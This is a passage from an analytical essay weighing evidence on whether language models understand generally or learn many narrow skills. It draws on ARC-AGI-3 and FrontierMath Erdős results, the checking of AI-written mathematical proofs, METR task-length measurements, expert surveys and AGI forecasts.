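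This shows that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but not how much they helped. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights, scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and a network that small has hardly any room for general knowledge of the world. A system can evidently solve many of the puzzles without the kind of understanding that large-scale training is supposed to produce.

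In Chollet's measure, practice on similar puzzles adds to a system's priors, so the same score then indicates less intelligence. The paper applies this idea to reasoning models, which do well where they have enough knowledge of the subject and a reliable way to check answers. It argues from this pattern that their reasoning depends on task-specific training in a way that human reasoning doesn't. This is close to the many-skills reading, except that the models learn chains of reasoning instead of answers.

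The games make brute force much harder. ARC Prize stops a model on a level once it has taken five times as many actions as people usually take, and the designers aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. But with OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

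The action count leaves out reasoning, so Astra may have tried many moves internally before making one. But that would require some representation of what each move would lead to, which is a world model in the formal sense. In its notes on one game, Astra tracked the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and the fact that it was carrying nothing. In a separate test where Astra could write and run programs, it built a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

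Internal search may still be expensive. Astra's run with the standard harness averaged about $475 per game over the test's 55 hidden games, and its best run with OpenAI's settings averaged about $340. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. A model can therefore learn from less experience than a person but use far more resources, which the action count doesn't measure.

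Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

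Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader, though smaller, gains. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained, so the comparison can't show whether such training caused the pattern.

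Astra's results make it hard to argue that the model has only stored answers or fixed strategies. The designers made the hidden games differ from the public ones and from one another, so Astra could not easily have learned each game's rules through practice. But practice could have taught it how to investigate a small grid game by trying each key, seeing what moves and guessing the goal. That skill would transfer to other games of this kind, but it might not help a model learn how an unfamiliar company handles its accounts.

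If ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability, a large gain on it should come with gains elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra matched Sol's score of 61 at launch on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, doing better on some tasks and worse on others. A day later, the firm replaced that version of the index with one that had harder tasks, so the old one may have been too easy to show the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that general ability rose as much as the ARC-AGI-3 score. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on his original puzzles predicts success at anything else.

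In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize's Kamradt called Astra a step change in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. ARC Prize describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

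### Why a new test gets old

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 came close to solving it. Models passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

Developers can tune their systems to a published test even when its questions stay secret. Four competitions reused the same 100 hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants can learn a little from each score about which methods work and gradually fit their systems to puzzles they have never seen, which is a milder form of contamination. Making the hidden games unlike the public ones reduces the risk, but a developer can still commission or generate many other games to train on.

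Another approach uses tasks that can be generated without limit. *SuperARC*, which Hector Zenil and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2026, tests whether a system can find the rule behind a sequence. It is based on algorithmic probability, the same preference for short programs that Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses. Zenil and colleagues report that some newer language models did worse than older ones, which counts against the assumption that each new release has more general ability than the last.

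That finding could have a less interesting cause, such as developers tuning the newer models for other kinds of answer. The scoring is also open to objection because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and for short sequences the choice of language can matter more than the differences between the sequences. A short description of past data may also generalise badly, as the rule "true if above zero" did. And an endless supply of questions doesn't guarantee new kinds of question. Chollet avoided using a program to generate most of his puzzles because anyone who worked out the program could solve them all.

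Whether a task is new depends on what a model has been trained on, so the scores most relevant to generality come from the first models to face an unfamiliar format. On ARC-AGI-3, those models scored below 1 percent, but the standard harness lowered the scores of at least OpenAI's models, and nobody knows how well they would have done with their reasoning preserved. A cleaner test would keep its format secret until the day of the test and run each model once, with the memory settings its users normally have.

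## Performance on open research problems and paid work

A model that solves an open research problem can't have memorised the solution, because nobody knew it. An ordinary paid job combines abilities that tests usually measure separately. A freelancer may have to interpret a vague request, find missing facts, use several programs and notice that figures from earlier in the week were wrong.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They relied on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom to tell which problems were open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

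### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose authors know the answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 percent of them at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. That version has 43 problems. systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, explains that two of them are public and that the main scores come from the private ones, so Astra probably solved 40 of 41. The rise is remarkable, but a known answer can leak, and OpenAI funded the original set, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges. (Epoch AI is the research institute that runs the benchmark.)

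Epoch's newer set has 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For each problem, it gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

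Writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it, so the scores may understate what the models discovered. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

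Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the other problems. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7 percent. If every attempt at every problem had a 7 percent chance of success, Astra would solve a given problem six times out of six about once in 7 million. So the results depend much more on the problem than on luck. Astra can reliably solve a few of these problems and, at these budgets, hardly any of the rest, although Bloom judged all of them difficult.

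A list of successes can be misleading because it leaves out the failed attempts. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved. In August, OpenAI had announced ten new results from Astra at a cost of less than $2,000 each. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

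### What has been verified since October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9 percent of the problems.

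A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. By 29 October, people or models had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch's set, and many of those solutions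 came from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in the code, so someone has to check that it matches the intended problem. The accompanying paper may also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

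Outsiders have not been able to check every later claim. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. On the same day, it published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the specialists examining the disproof, including two of the hypothesis's originators, stress that their participation doesn't certify the result.

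The most thoroughly checked of the famous results is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the statement experts had already vetted, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

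### How much came from people

Alpöge's proof is very good evidence that the theorem is true, but how much Claude contributed is less clear. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he said, and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found that approach alone, or whether Alpöge would have made any progress without Claude.

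OpenAI's October batch appears to involve less help. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was "open", and says the best-known result, a partial one on the Riemann Hypothesis, took more than one prompt. But outsiders can't run the model, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can replicate them. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI denies this.

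An earlier exercise called First Proof had rules meant to exclude human help. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved but not published. They found that publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. OpenAI thought at least six of its in-house proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* adds that experts worked alongside OpenAI's models, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

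### Understanding or search

A critic can accept all the verified proofs and still argue that the models found them by searching. Search works unusually well in mathematics because the proof checker Lean can reject thousands of invalid proofs and accept a valid one.

A proof checker such as Lean can't make up for a model that chooses steps poorly. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one badly chosen step ruins it. A model that chooses each step well half the time would need about $10^{30}$ attempts on average, while one that chooses well 95 percent of the time would need about 170. Real models can backtrack, so these figures exaggerate the difference. But Lean only detects invalid steps, so the model still has to judge which valid steps will help complete the proof.

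The judgement may consist largely of knowing the literature. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* examines two of the ten results from August. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension, using an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper. The other showed that a certain kind of group exists, and the key step in the proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". The article credits the model with superhuman patience for assembling pieces rather than a profound leap.

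Mathematicians also combine known ideas, and often publish the result. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI's paper on the Erdős benchmark, makes the same point and says it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls between reproducing known work and real research. To combine two ideas in a new way, a model has to recognise that they fit a problem neither was written for, which is transfer, at least within mathematics. The proofs therefore refute the view that models only store answers, and they make it hard to believe that models' skills are tied to particular types of question. They fit a version of the many-skills reading in which the skills are proof techniques that combine freely, but such skills would already be quite general within mathematics.

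Hector Zenil, who found that some newer models did worse on his sequence test, objects in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the systems that prove theorems are no longer just language models, because developers connect them to symbolic tools. That is a good reason not to credit their results entirely to training on text, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, since a mathematician who uses a computer algebra program may still understand the problem.

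Some of the criticism concerns people's understanding rather than the model's. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, that the code "is full of garbage", and that most of the argument will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers could test the model's understanding by asking Claude which parts of the 17 million lines can be removed, and recording its answer before anyone tries deleting them. Otherwise, Claude could delete pieces at random and use Lean to check which deletions matter.

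### Work that no program can check

Reinforcement learning favours subjects where answers can be scored, so both readings predict great progress in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models might therefore solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

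The research organisation METR measures how long a task models can manage, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. In late 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. The curve has the form

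$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the length of the task, $h$ the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates give a $\beta$ of about 0.58. By this curve, the model would fail on about one five-minute task in twelve, yet succeed on more than 40 percent of tasks that take a person eight hours. Task length is evidently a poor guide to what the model finds hard. METR has since measured much longer horizons, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current suite has too few long tasks.

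Research also involves judgements that no program can score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and an author who has already answered a question may judge another answer harshly. Still, the agents completed the work that could be tested by running code but did not produce findings that the original authors found convincing.

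Studies of freelance work gave worse results, though they tested older models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Many of the projects depend on visual design and specialist software, so this figure is weak evidence of how well agents do office work that is mainly text. It is also weak evidence of how well the best models perform as of late 2026.

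Running a small shop tests judgement over weeks. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 stocked and priced goods for the company's office. It sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and they had to check costs before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, although the agent remained easy to mislead. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

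### The over-practised student

Sutskever offered an explanation for this unevenness, and for why models generalise so much worse than people, in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem available and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He said language models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers gather all the competition problems they can find and generate more.

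The alternative explanation is that models lack an employee's memory and access to colleagues and records. A new employee also makes mistakes in the first week, but remembers the corrections, knows whom to ask and can look up how the firm handled the last order. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, as Transformer notes, so the model starts each job without the experience of the previous one unless the software around it keeps notes. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory settings, which supports this explanation, and the second phase of the shop trial is also consistent with it.

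Missing context can't explain every failure, though. In Sutskever's example, the model keeps bringing back an old bug even though it has the whole conversation available. But his diagnosis can't easily explain how one model produced new proofs across much of mathematics, unless practice in mathematics generalises widely within the subject and poorly outside it.

Researchers could test whether the problem is missing context or poor generalisation by comparing a model with people new to a job that developers have no reason to train for, such as cataloguing a regional archive. Both would get the same files, software, saved notes and corrections. If the problem is missing context, the model should need about as many corrections as the people before its work is acceptable. If the problem is poor generalisation, it should need many more, and corrections on letters should do little to improve its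 work on photographs. The researchers could then train a copy of the model on thousands of practice catalogues. If the copy improved greatly at cataloguing but not at other archive work, it would resemble Sutskever's first student.

Researchers should also test freelancers under a model's usual conditions, with only a written brief, no chance to ask questions and no memory of the previous day. If the freelancers' work gets nearly as bad as the model's, much of the gap in quality comes from the conditions.

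## What experts believe and how past predictions turned out

Researchers who study language models disagree about how much the models understand, and a few surveys have measured the disagreement. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main venues since 2019, about 5 percent of all who met that criterion. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and guessed how many others would agree.

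| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, will be enough to practically solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

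Agreement with the first statement rose to 67 percent when the model could also learn from images or other data.

Agreeing with the first statement only requires believing that some future model could understand something, while agreeing with the last requires believing that existing techniques could solve every important problem. A researcher who thinks that text can teach a good deal could accept the first and reject the last, so the 17 percent doesn't mean that everyone else thought scaling would fail to produce understanding. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so the even split reflects disagreement about the word's meaning as well as about models.

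The survey result also depends on who answered. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only about 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. If Americans had made up 35 percent of the sample, overall agreement would have been about 46 percent.

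The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked more directly about scaling. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reports that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly in academia (AAAI, 2025), but they chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered on reasoning and 31 percent on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

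In an October 2026 survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what it would take to reach AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was first trained for. Of the researchers, 52.4 percent said a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, 19.4 percent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 percent said they might be.

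The difference between 76 and 52 percent may not reflect a fall in scepticism, because the two surveys reached different people and "current methods" may include improvements that "scaling up" leaves out. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 23 people (22.3 percent) said AGI already exists but only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it.

Experts' forecasts can differ by decades depending on the question they are asked. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. They put the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see what would protect any occupation for another 56 years if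 machines could already do every task better and more cheaply. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the wording may contribute.

These surveys are good evidence that specialists haven't reached a consensus. They add little evidence about the models themselves, because respondents were mostly judging results that anyone can examine, and the earlier surveys covered much weaker models than those of late 2026.

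### Predictions by sceptics

Bender and Koller used the story of the octopus to argue that text alone can't teach meaning. In 2020 they supported the argument with two small tests of GPT-2, which gave useless replies to a request for help with a bear and couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that even this sum was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, released the same year and also trained only on text, got about three quarters of two-digit additions right. Later models also give sensible advice about bears, but they have had other kinds of training too, so the arithmetic is clearer evidence that the prediction was wrong.

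LeCun made a similar prediction in January 2022, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He believed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains this. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. GPT-4's pretraining text mostly ended in September 2021, so the model probably didn't get the answer from the interview.

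LeCun's example no longer holds, but the idea behind it persists. AAAI's March 2025 report stated that text doesn't contain the mundane knowledge people take for granted, and that an agent with a body can get this common sense only by interacting with the world.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the AAAI report, made a broader claim in 2025. Landymore quotes him as saying that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued, and that this had started to become obvious about a year earlier. Models have since improved enormously at unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems. But developers had turned to reinforcement learning and longer computation, and the phrase "in the conventional sense" arguably limits Russell's claim to bigger networks and more text. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar conclusion,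 reached in November 2026 by Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, that scaling is hitting limits. Russell and the study may both be right about pretraining, but anyone who took Russell to mean that progress would stall was wrong.

### Announcements of general intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 Noema essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas sees language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model.

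Later announcements used other standards. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like NVIDIA at zero. At about the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI, though still uneven, within a couple of years. The commentary in Nature applied another standard, comparing models with individual people.

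According to Musser, OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize did not claim this, although Astra scored nearly perfectly on its games. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before it was popular, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less. A model trained on trillions of tokens fails Bach's standard almost by definition, however well it performs, but a model could meet Huang's while understanding very little outside software and marketing.

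In March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which is very hard to refute because it claims only that something could happen. His predictions at Davos in January 2026 were more definite and are easier to check. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted AI would take over all software developers' work within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. The first prediction is due in January 2027 and will probably fail as worded, because AI would have to do all of the work. But it could fail simply because companies were slow to change how they work, so a failure would be weak evidence about what the models understand.

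*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the last of nine predictions in the October 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. The prediction was "AGI 2027", and nobody can score it because it came with no definition of AGI. The omission is odd because the report is one of the few that grade their own forecasts. Of its ten predictions from the year before, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

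People on both sides have money at stake. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of imminent AGI help justify huge spending on computing hardware, and LeCun now has a company, AMI Labs, developing an alternative to language models. These financial interests are a reason to look for testable predictions from both sides.

### What a failed prediction refutes

LeCun claimed that text leaves out much of everyday physics, and that nothing in the available text would let a model work out what happens to an object on a moving table. The model's success shows that at least one of these claims is false. Someone defending LeCun could give up the second, since people do write about cups on trays and luggage on carts, and a model could generalise from those descriptions. But that would weaken the first claim too. If a model can learn about tables from sentences about trays, text contains more everyday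 physics than its explicit explanations cover.

Bender and Koller have another way out. They define meaning as a link to something outside language, so they can say that a model completes the sum with "eight" without knowing what eight means. That reply is consistent, but it has a cost. Let $T$ be their theory, $F$ a model's failure on the test and $S$ its success. Probability theory requires that

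$$P(T) = P(T \mid F)\,P(F) + P(T \mid S)\,P(S).$$

Confidence in the theory before a test must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, so if a failure would raise it, a success must lower it. If someone starts at 50 percent confidence and expects a model to fail 90 percent of the time if the theory is true and 50 percent of the time if it is false, a failure should raise their confidence to 64 percent and a success should lower it to 17 percent. Someone who would stay at 50 percent after a success must also stay there after a failure. Anyone who holds that GPT-3's correct sums don't count against the theory therefore can't treat GPT-2's wrong sums as evidence for it.

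People who think models have a general understanding can blame almost any failure on the software used to run the model, missing context, or a slip in applying a rule the model knows. People who think models have learned many separate skills can similarly attribute almost any success to test questions leaking into the training data or to practice on similar tasks. Each explanation is sometimes right. On Chollet's tests, better memory settings raised scores, and at least one model had evidently seen the puzzles in training.

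Such explanations are sometimes right, so nobody can ban them, but people can say before a test which ones they will accept. A sceptic could specify how much practice on similar tasks would disqualify a success, and an optimist could agree that the memory settings are fair. Few of the predictions above came with such conditions. LeCun's example was wrong, but it was more useful than most because it was specific enough for anyone to try.

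### How the readings lead to different forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Two forecasts from spring 2026 show how much can depend on the answer.

The slower forecast comes from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. According to Lee, the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

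The faster forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It concerns a narrower milestone, AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Lee reports that in April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the project expected this in 2028. The project draws on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and assumes this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

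A simplified calculation shows why that leads to an early date. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 415 times as long, or 8.7 doublings. Models would reach that length in late 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or around the end of 2030 if each takes seven.

The forecasts don't contradict each other, because an AI company's coding is a small part of non-physical work. Someone who thinks success in software reflects a general ability would expect AI to do the rest of that work fairly soon, and would consider 2050 much too late. If models instead learn many separate skills, coding comes early because it is easy to practise and score, and other jobs may take longer.

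The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. Experts who were too cautious about benchmarks are probably too cautious about AGI as well if benchmarks track one general ability. But if benchmarks track skills developers have trained models on, the experts may have underestimated only how quickly developers can add such skills, and 2050 could still be a reasonable estimate for work that is hard to train models on.

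Progress towards AGI could still be fast even if language models learn many separate skills rather than a general understanding. AI research might be one of the skills that developers can train, in which case models with no general understanding could help to design systems that have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more sceptical position, that current architectures may be unable to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could. If so, automating an AI company's coding by 2028 would speed up its engineering but wouldn't produce the new architecture that AGI requires.
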